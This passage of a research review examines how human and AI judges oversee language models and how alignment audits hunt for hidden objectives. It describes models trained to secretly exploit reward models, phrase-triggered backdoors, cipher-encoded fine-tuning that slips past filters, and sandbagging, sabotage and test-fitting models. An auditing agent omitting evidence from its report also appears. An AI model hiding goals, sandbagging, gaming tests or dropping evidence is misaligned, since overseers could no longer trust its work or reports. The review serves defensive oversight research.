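sure of it. This holds for every answer that survives the search, so even an unbiased judge would grow more confident in most of the wrong ones. Bias enters if the judge's confidence rises much further, as if the search would have exposed almost any error. The study can't show how much of the rise was of each kind.

Ten more people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 judges, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. This group was very small, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random. Still, judges who saw the AI's answer seem to have gained almost nothing from it.

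### Hiding the model's answer

Judges might do better if they researched a question before seeing the model's answer. Suppose that judges are right 73% of the time on their own, the model is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. A judge and the model would then agree on about 62% of two-choice questions and be right on 89% of those. Their disagreements would show which answers need a second look. A judge who sees the model's answer first loses much of this information, because the judge may agree only out of deference.

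Real errors are not independent, because some questions are hard for everyone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions ranging from science to spotting deception. The model was wrong and most people were right on only 8.9% of the questions.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people checking facts relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed them its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Similarly, in Irons and colleagues' experiment, retrieved passages worked better than generated explanations for catching errors.

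Showing several answers doesn't necessarily hide which one the model ranks first. Xu and colleagues gave people the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on questions where the model's confidence was low. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that explanations for and against a claim did reduce over-reliance on wrong explanations, but people did not do significantly better with them than with a search engine.

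Judges can sometimes guess the answer without seeing it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned with its developers' goals. The evaluator knows what the model claims, and may believe it because the model is competent at everything else. AI judges have a similar weakness. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that one false note from a supposed authority overturned up to 40% of AI judges' correct verdicts, even when they had collected decisive evidence.

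### Comparison with simple deference

In debate, one of the main proposals for scalable oversight, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always defers scores 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which judges were more accurate with debate than with this kind of consultancy.

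*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result with people who often started from false beliefs about obscure technologies. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate also improved the match between confidence and accuracy, and consultancy made it worse.

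But few people would use an adviser that is wrong half the time. Carro and colleagues also tested five commercial models as judges, and these chose the right statement 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. A person who copied one of them would have done far better than the people who read debates. The study set out to test whether debate corrects false beliefs and found that it does, but this doesn't show that debate is the best way to get a right answer.

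A fairer comparison is "open consultancy", where the model chooses which answer to defend. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested it with weak AI judges. Judges did slightly better with open consultancy than with debate when the stronger model chose correctly, but much worse when it chose wrongly. If the model is usually right, debate's small loss on many questions can cancel its large gain on a few. Recchia and colleagues knew of no method that had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposes a harder version where developers also train the model to be as convincing as possible. Its errors might then become as persuasive as those Wen and colleagues found after RLHF.

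The comparison with deference gets harder to win as models improve. Let *m* be the share of the model's answers that are right. A judge who always defers scores *m*. On two-choice questions, a judge who sometimes overrides the model scores more than this only if

*H* × (1 − *m*) > *F* × *m*

where *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. When the model is right 75% of the time, the hit rate must be more than three times the false-alarm rate. The judges in the first study managed only about twice. For a model that is right 95% of the time, it must be more than 19 times as high.

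A judge who always defers to the model catches none of its errors, and so would give no protection against a model that was right on ordinary questions and deliberately wrong on a few important ones. Those errors would barely lower the judge's overall accuracy. Tests of debate, or of critiques in which a model points out flaws in an answer, therefore need to report how often judges reject wrong answers, as well as whether they are more accurate overall than a judge who always defers.

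### The missing control group

Recchia and colleagues told every judge in both studies that the model was usually right, so they could not measure the statement's effect. Judges might have deferred just as much without it, because they knew so little about the questions. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment, people expected GPT-4 to be right about 60% of the time without being told anything about its accuracy.

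The tutorial in the first study also told judges that the assistant had "read many, many books and internet articles". This description of its training may have made the assistant seem like an authority on law and medicine. But a careful judge could also have taken it as a reason to doubt the assistant on Lojban, because very little text exists in that language. Every judge read this description, so its effect is unknown too.

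A follow-up experiment could compare three groups of judges. The first would hear nothing about the model's reliability, the second would hear that it is right 75% of the time, and the third would hear which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. If the second group accepted more wrong answers than the first, the reliability statement would be harmful. The third group's results would show whether more specific information could prevent that harm.

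## AI reviewers shown who produced the work and how

Organisations increasingly use one language model to check another's work. The AI conference AAAI-26 attached an AI-written review to each of its 22,977 fully reviewed papers (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026, *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*). AI reviewers often see who or what produced the work, or an account of how it was done, and this information could sway them as it can sway people. Any such effect is easier to measure in models than in people, because a model starts each conversation with no memory of the last, so it can judge the same work under every description.

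### Accounts of how the work was done

AI agents often return an answer with a list of the steps they report taking. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this list a procedural trace and tests whether it changes an AI reviewer's decisions. A trace describes how the agent produced a single answer, not how the model was trained.

The researchers built 19 tasks from Yelp restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The AI reviewer sees four candidates, seven excerpts from customer reviews, and an assistant's recommendation. The recommendation either meets every requirement or contains a planted error that breaks exactly one. When a recommendation is wrong, the reviewer is always shown the evidence against it. In this task, the wrong recommendation is too expensive, and one excerpt complains about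 an "$80 substandard meal for two".

Each recommendation came with one of four traces:

- no trace;
- a concise trace of four steps;
- a detailed trace, which went through the requirements one by one and said that the restaurant met each of them;
- a "flawed-verification" trace, which added that the assistant had re-examined one particular requirement. For wrong recommendations, this was the requirement that the restaurant broke, so the claim was false.

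The traces came from templates and always supported the recommendation, so they gave no clue to whether it was right.

The researchers also varied what they call attribution. In one arm, a tag on each excerpt named the restaurant it described. In the other, the tag gave only the topic and whether the comment was positive or negative. Five models judged every combination three times, producing 4,551 usable decisions. The researchers told the models that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should check its claims against the evidence.

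The table shows the combined results for the arm without attribution.

| Trace | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Flawed verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

With both arms combined, the models caught 99.3% to 100% of the planted errors at every trace level and identified the requirement the restaurant broke in 98.1% of these cases. A false claim to have checked that requirement didn't mislead them. But false alarms rose by about 21 points, so the traces made the models stricter. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, generated explanations had the opposite effect on people, who accepted more answers and missed more errors.

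Chen and colleagues conclude that traces change an AI reviewer's threshold but not its ability to detect errors. The errors were too easy to show whether traces affect that ability, so the steady d′ is weaker evidence than it looks. With hit rates at or near 100%, d′ depends heavily on the usual correction for perfect scores, which varies with the number of decisions. A perfect score counts as 99.8% for all five models together, with 285 wrong recommendations, but as 99.1% for a single model with 57. The thresholds published for Qwen3-Next, the model with the most false alarms, imply that its d′ fell from about 2.2 without a trace to about 0.7 with the flawed-verification trace. For Gemma 3, another of the five models, d′ rose from about 1.9 to 2.2.

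### What attribution changed

Naming the restaurant on each excerpt greatly reduced false alarms, but they still rose with the trace in three of the five models.

| AI reviewer | Correct recommendations rejected, without attribution | With attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | no clear change |

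The first figure in each pair is for no trace and the second for the flawed-verification trace.

The models had to give reasons, and Chen and colleagues sorted all 934 false alarms by the reason given. When the excerpts did not name the restaurant, the model said in about 60% of false alarms that it could not tell which restaurant an excerpt described. This was a fair complaint from a reviewer told to verify every claim, and it disappeared once the excerpts included names. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the model rejected a restaurant because no review confirmed one of the requirements. In most of the others, it cited evidence that it mistakenly thought counted against the restaurant.

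It isn't clear what in the traces caused the extra rejections. Chen and colleagues argue that it was the claims of verification rather than the length, partly because the longest trace caused no more false alarms than the detailed one. But every long trace also claimed more checks, so the experiment can't fully separate the two.

In 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, a reviewer shown a detailed trace would catch about 7 more errors than one shown no trace, but would also reject about 105 more correct recommendations. Showing the trace is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. The reviewer's confidence would not always help distinguish correct rejections from wrong ones. Qwen3-Next reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

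Chen and colleagues did not test concealed errors, where the reviewer lacks the evidence or has to dig for it. They say that a trace might hide such an error, so the near-perfect hit rate may not hold there. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared three AI judges whose prices differed at least tenfold and found that what the judges saw mattered more than which judge was used. When a judge could not see the material that answers had to respect, revising the answers on its feedback made them worse than the originals.

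### Work labelled as human or AI

A provenance label gives a reviewer even less information than a trace does. Telling programmers that a machine wrote the code had mixed effects. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people and three language models rate the logic of the same comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Each person saw either the same label on every comment or no label. All the comments were written by people with AI assistance, regardless of the label.

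| What the label said | People's average rating of fallacious comments (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| No label | 2.40 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

People rated sound comments at about 3.8 under every label, so the human labels made them worse at telling bad arguments from good ones rather than more generous in general. The AI label didn't make people more critical than no label did, so there is no sign that it helped them find errors.

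The labels did not significantly affect how well the three AI judges separated fallacies from sound comments. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 separated them less well than people who believed an AI had written the comments. The two models rated sound comments only about 0.7 points above fallacious ones, compared with about 1.3 points for those people.

AI judges respond to such labels in other tasks. In *Label Effects* (2026), Sun, Wu and colleagues found that all eight models they tested trusted the same answer to a health question more when it was labelled as written by a human. People did too, by 3.80 to 3.67 on a five-point scale. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o picked the first of two stories 78% of the time when the labels said that a human wrote the first and a language model the second, and 62% of the time when the labels were swapped. For explanations of factual questions,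 the figures were 45% and 41%. Labels may matter more where quality is a matter of taste, but Sun and colleagues found that they also affect trust in factual answers. Neither experiment measured how many errors the judges caught.

### Scientific papers that disclose AI use

Many conferences now require authors to state how they used AI, which tells reviewers something about how the work was done. Leysen and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and replaced only this statement. Six AI reviewers then rated the papers from 0 to 10, in 23,652 reviews in total.

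Telling reviewers that AI had helped with writing, code or research advice made no significant difference to their ratings. Three reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when told that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors checking each step. Gemini 4 Argon lowered its ratings by 0.48 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 0.19 when they gave only a rating. All six reviewers gave lower ratings, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points, when told that AI had done everything. The largest drop, from Gemini 3.8 Flash, shrank to 0.51 when the model had to write a review before rating the paper.

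Small penalties can still change whether a paper is accepted. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the best-rated 27.4% of papers. If one accepted paper disclosed that an agent had run its experiments, the three reviewers that penalised this would reject it 8 to 18 percentage points more often than the normal inconsistency between two reviews would explain.

Leysen and colleagues call this a bias, because the reviewers lowered their ratings without checking the code or data. A reviewer might reasonably expect more hidden mistakes in experiments that an agent ran. But applying the same penalty to good and bad papers would only change the threshold for accepting them. The experiment had no planted errors, so it can't show whether the statement also led the reviewers to find more real faults.

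### Models judging their own work

Researchers have often found that language models rate their own output above that of other models, a tendency called self-preference. This need not be a bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a work's quality from the effect of a judge believing the work is its own. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, which left no writing style to recognise, and then rated their own and one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Without labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own choices 1.09 points above the other models' choices, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's choices highly. Self-preference on the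 average rating vanished after the study controlled for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

The researchers then added the label "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised ratings by 0.43 points relative to the other label, while the true source made no significant difference. In a second test, with research proposals, the same label raised overall ratings by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.12. Neither task had right answers, so these results show that the labels changed scores, but not whether they changed which errors reviewers caught.

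Some recent models seem to favour their own writing even when it is unlabelled. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), three models rated 90 AI-written texts from 0 to 10. After adjustment for each judge's strictness and each writer's quality, GPT-6.1 Sol rated its own family's texts 0.34 points too high and Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 points too high, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated its own 0.28 points too low. A file name that credited a language model instead of a person lowered all three judges' ratings by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average.

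Averages can hide larger effects on single documents. In Popov's earlier test on four of his own texts, the average effect was close to zero, but Gemini 4 Argon scored one text 0.24 points higher and another 0.35 points lower when the file name credited "Chen" instead of "Sergey".

The clearest evidence about missed errors comes from models that check their own code. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write repairs for real software problems and rate how likely each repair was to be correct. The software's own tests then showed which repairs worked. The researchers measured how often a working repair got a higher rating than a failing one, for pairs picked at random:

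| Where the model rated its own repair | Working repair rated higher |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 99% |
| In its next reply in the same conversation | 92% |
| In the same reply that contained the repair | 89% |

The models became more lenient mainly by overrating failed repairs, which also made them worse at telling good work from bad. When a model rated another model's repairs in the same formats, the figure stayed at 99%. A developer who tested an AI reviewer only on other models' code would therefore overestimate how well it checks its own code.

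Stating in words who had written the code had much less effect. In a test on insecure code, ratings usually stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named the judge itself, another model or nobody as the author. Khullar and colleagues treat this effect as very weak and Chae and colleagues treat theirs as a substantial bias, but the two effects are similar in size relative to their scales. The position of the work in the conversation is what harmed error detection in the code experiment, and starting a new conversation removes that problem.

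### Information about reliability and training

AI reviewers can also misuse accurate performance information. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models the rules that governed a simulated partner's performance, along with the costs of errors and of checking. In 32 scenarios, a check cost more than it was worth. Claude Sonnet 5 checked anyway in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the seven models' 108 needless checks, 61 would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved the next decision. Only GPT-5.6 Sol largely avoided the mistake. The models had no actual work to inspect, so the experiment tested when they chose to check, not what they would find.

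There appears to be no published experiment in which an AI judge was told how the model under review was trained. The closest experiments label text with a model's name. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the preference score for Claude's text fell from 60% when it was correctly labeled to 18.48% when it was labeled as Gemini's. A judge may have learned a lot about both models from its training data, including how they were trained, but the experiment can't show which belief lowered the score.

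## Investigators searching for a hidden training objective

In most of these experiments, reviewers read a description of the model's training, which they could believe or ignore. In an alignment audit, investigators check whether a model has aims or habits that its developers did not want, and they can search the training data for evidence. They judge the model as a whole, so a hit is flagging a flawed model and a false alarm is flagging a benign one.

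### A model trained to please its graders

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model a secret objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. The objective was to do whatever reward models, which stand in for human raters in RLHF, would score highly. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on documents claiming that reward models give high scores to certain features that don't improve an answer. They then trained it to exploit some of these supposed flaws and keep the objective secret. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about in the documents, so it seems to have learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

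Four teams investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes, without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and all three found the objective. The fourth team had neither and did not find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, although the teams also used behavioural tests and interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's internal activity. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that asking the model directly about its aims did not work under realistic conditions.

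Four teams are too few to show how much the data helped. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without data. That team also lacked the weights, so the comparison can't separate the value of the data from the value of looking inside the model.

AI agents can play the same game repeatedly, but people can't, because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes such a replay. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning instead of exact wording, were key to winning. Single agents often fixated on an early hypothesis. The success rates may be too high, because Anthropic also used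 this game while developing the agents.

### From clue to conclusion

In one of these replays, interpretability tools led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and a test confirmed it. This is only a clue, because the agent still has to explain the behavior. A search of the training data could explain it if the search found a document about what reward models supposedly like.

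Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, give a more complete example from a related problem. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. A malicious customer can use this to remove the model's safeguards, and can write the harmful training examples in a cipher so that content filters miss them. An AI auditor uncovered such an attack in four steps:

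1. It opened three examples from the training data and worked out the cipher.
2. It encoded a dangerous request and sent it to the model as it was before and after fine-tuning.
3. The original model replied that the message seemed to be scrambled, while the fine-tuned model answered in cipher.
4. The auditor decoded the answer, found harmful instructions and concluded that the fine-tuning was malicious.

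The fine-tuned model seemed fairly safe when it received harmful requests in plain English. Without the data, the auditor would have had no reason to try that cipher.

Auditors can sometimes recover evidence about training from the model itself. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treated other users normally. An AI investigator rarely noticed this by chatting with the models, but did better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic, as the users in the training data had. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

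### Why the data helped these investigators

Most of Chen and Sundar's participants overlooked a racial skew in the faces they were shown. The teams in Marks and colleagues' game had several advantages. They were researchers who knew how language models learn, and they had been asked to investigate, whereas Chen and Sundar's participants were thinking about whether the faces looked happy. The teams also had more time and could alternate between the data and the model, using odd behaviour to decide what to search for and the search results to decide what to test next.

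Once found, the evidence was also easier to recognise than the skew in the faces, which was visible only across many images. The documents in Marks and colleagues' data described the supposed flaws in words, so a team that found one had much of the answer.

No experiment has tested these advantages one at a time, but Sheshadri and colleagues' results show that good evidence alone isn't enough to identify a model's hidden behavior. One of their models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. An interpretability tool pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the AI investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Investigators read summaries that described this directly but mistook it for sycophancy.

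The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily investigators find it. Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They succeeded in only 22.2% of attempts on models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger kind. Marks and colleagues' model learned partly from documents, so it may have been easier to audit than a model whose objective arose by accident.

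### Auditors with and without the training data

Egler and colleagues varied which tools an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, could use. They took eight malicious fine-tunes from earlier research and five benign ones, and ran 20 audits of each for every combination of tools. It gave each fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10.

They summarised the scores with a measure called AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a malicious fine-tune gets a higher score than one of a benign fine-tune. Guessing gives 0.5. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory,

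d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

The d′ column below comes from this formula. The last column shows the hit rate when the threshold for flagging a fine-tune produces false alarms in 1% of benign audits.

| What the auditor could use | AUROC | d′ | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 0.563 | 0.2 | 1.4% |
| A standard safety test | 0.761 | 1.0 | 19.4% |
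| Training data | 0.849 | 1.5 | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 0.788 | 1.1 | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and a safety test adapted to the data | 0.865 | 1.6 | 47.7% |
| All tools | 0.811 | 1.2 | 56.2% |

An auditor with only the training data did far better than one that could only question the models. Letting the auditor do both gave no further improvement, partly because a persistent auditor can also get a benign model to misbehave. The hit rate rose most when the auditor could use what it found in the data to adapt a safety test, for instance by adding a trigger phrase to every request.

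The data alone were less useful when the examples looked harmless. The auditor had trouble with ciphers, with number sequences generated by a misaligned model, and with a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were harmful. Another tool, which summarised the whole dataset, helped it find the harmful 1%.

The last column is unstable because each combination of tools had only 100 benign audits, so a 1% limit allows a single false alarm. One combination not in the table had a hit rate of 4.2% at this limit but 59.5% at a 5% limit. The 100 audits also covered only five benign fine-tunes, one of which taught about insecure code and could reasonably worry an auditor.

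This experiment is one of the few that vary access to training information and count both hits and false alarms. It shows that access to the training data can improve an auditor's discrimination, not just make it more suspicious. But the auditor was an AI system that could examine the data itself, and the result may not hold for a person who is only told a sentence about the data.

### Knowing that there is a flaw

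Marks and colleagues' teams had good reason to think there was something to find. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) reports earlier tests that suggest how much such an expectation can matter. A backdoor is hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase in the prompt. When an AI reviewer examined the weights of two models and had to pick the one with a backdoor, it was right for all 17 pairs. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17 models that had backdoors.

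The pairs must have helped by giving the reviewer a clean model for comparison. They also removed the effect of the reviewer's threshold for flagging a model. A reviewer that needs strong evidence will let most single models pass, but it can still choose the more suspicious of two. The result of 2 out of 17 may therefore partly reflect caution. Real auditors, however, seldom know that exactly one of two models is bad.

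Lamerton and Roger varied the auditor's knowledge more finely. They trained models to favour one particular person secretly, and only under narrow conditions. Their auditors worked at five levels of knowledge:

| What the auditor knew | Result of a fixed set of tests |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | Nothing found |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | Nothing found |
| The conditions that bring out the loyalty | Nothing found |
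| Whom the model favours, but not the conditions | Loyalty in at most 17% of responses to any one test |
| Both the person and the conditions | A check of a known loyalty, no longer a search |

General suspicion did not help in these tests, and even the right person's name helped only a little. At the last level, Lamerton and Roger also used an AI auditor that held whole conversations with the models. It drew out loyal behaviour in 40% of its audits of the smallest trained model, but it also got behaviour that looked loyal in 70% of its audits of the same model without the secret training. Each model was audited only 20 times, but the result shows how an auditor with a very specific suspicion can prompt a model into seeming to confirm it. Auditors can guard against this by running the same tests on a model they know to be clean.

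Reading the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated 100 randomly chosen training conversations for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data were harmful examples, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were harmful. When the share was about 3%, 1 of the 3 with the highest rating was harmful. Finding one harmful conversation would be enough to start an investigation, and the monitor did not need to be told whom the model favoured.

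### Audits that include benign models

Every model in Marks and colleagues' game and in *AuditBench* had something to find, so an auditor who suspected every model would never have raised a false alarm. Two later games with human auditors included benign models.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages. The auditors could examine and question the models but weren't allowed to see the training data or methods. They had 160 person-hours, followed by another 80 in which they could also train the models.

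In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on three models trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two benign ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did. An AI agent first ran about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to reach a verdict.

| Audit | Flawed models flagged | Benign models flagged |
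|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, easier trial game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, main game, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, main game, second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Open sabotage | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The auditors in both games knew what kind of flaw to look for, so this knowledge can't explain why one audit succeeded and the other failed. In the first phase of the main sandbagging game, the auditors named a sandbagger as the only model that should be deployed. They caught it in the second phase, when training on a single correct answer sharply raised its scores, but then lost confidence that the other sandbagger was flawed.

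Knowing how the researchers had made the models could have prevented some of the false alarms. One benign model was a copy of a small model, padded with layers that did nothing so that it appeared larger. Its low scores looked suspicious for a model of its apparent size, but an auditor who knew about the padding would have expected them. The double negatives and changes of language would also have seemed less suspicious to an auditor who knew that the other team had added them as distractions.

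In the sabotage game, the AI agent working alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but left it out of its overall report, and those two saboteurs' average scores were no worse than the benign models' scores. The researcher found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations. Treutlein and colleagues expect that sabotage that looks like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch.

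### Comparing a model with what its training was for

Auditors can also use a statement of what the training was meant to achieve. In Bulut's main experiment, an AI reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, read a short brief stating that a fine-tune should improve a model's code for web requests and change nothing else. It also saw a one-page summary of the words that the change in weights affected most. Whenever the secret phrase appeared, the backdoored models wrote code that sent requests to a different address.

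The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.1. When Bulut removed the lines of the summary that revealed the new address, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, so it had been relying on those lines rather than on general suspicion. However, it missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address, and it was not significantly better than a simple script that read the same page.

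The brief determined what the reviewer counted as a flaw. When it said that the customer wanted requests to go to the new address, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the same 47 models. This was right, because a company may have good reason to move its requests, and the reviewer can't tell from the weights alone whether anyone asked for the change. But Bulut assumed that every brief was true. If an attacker could write the brief, the reviewer would probably approve the backdoor for the same reason.
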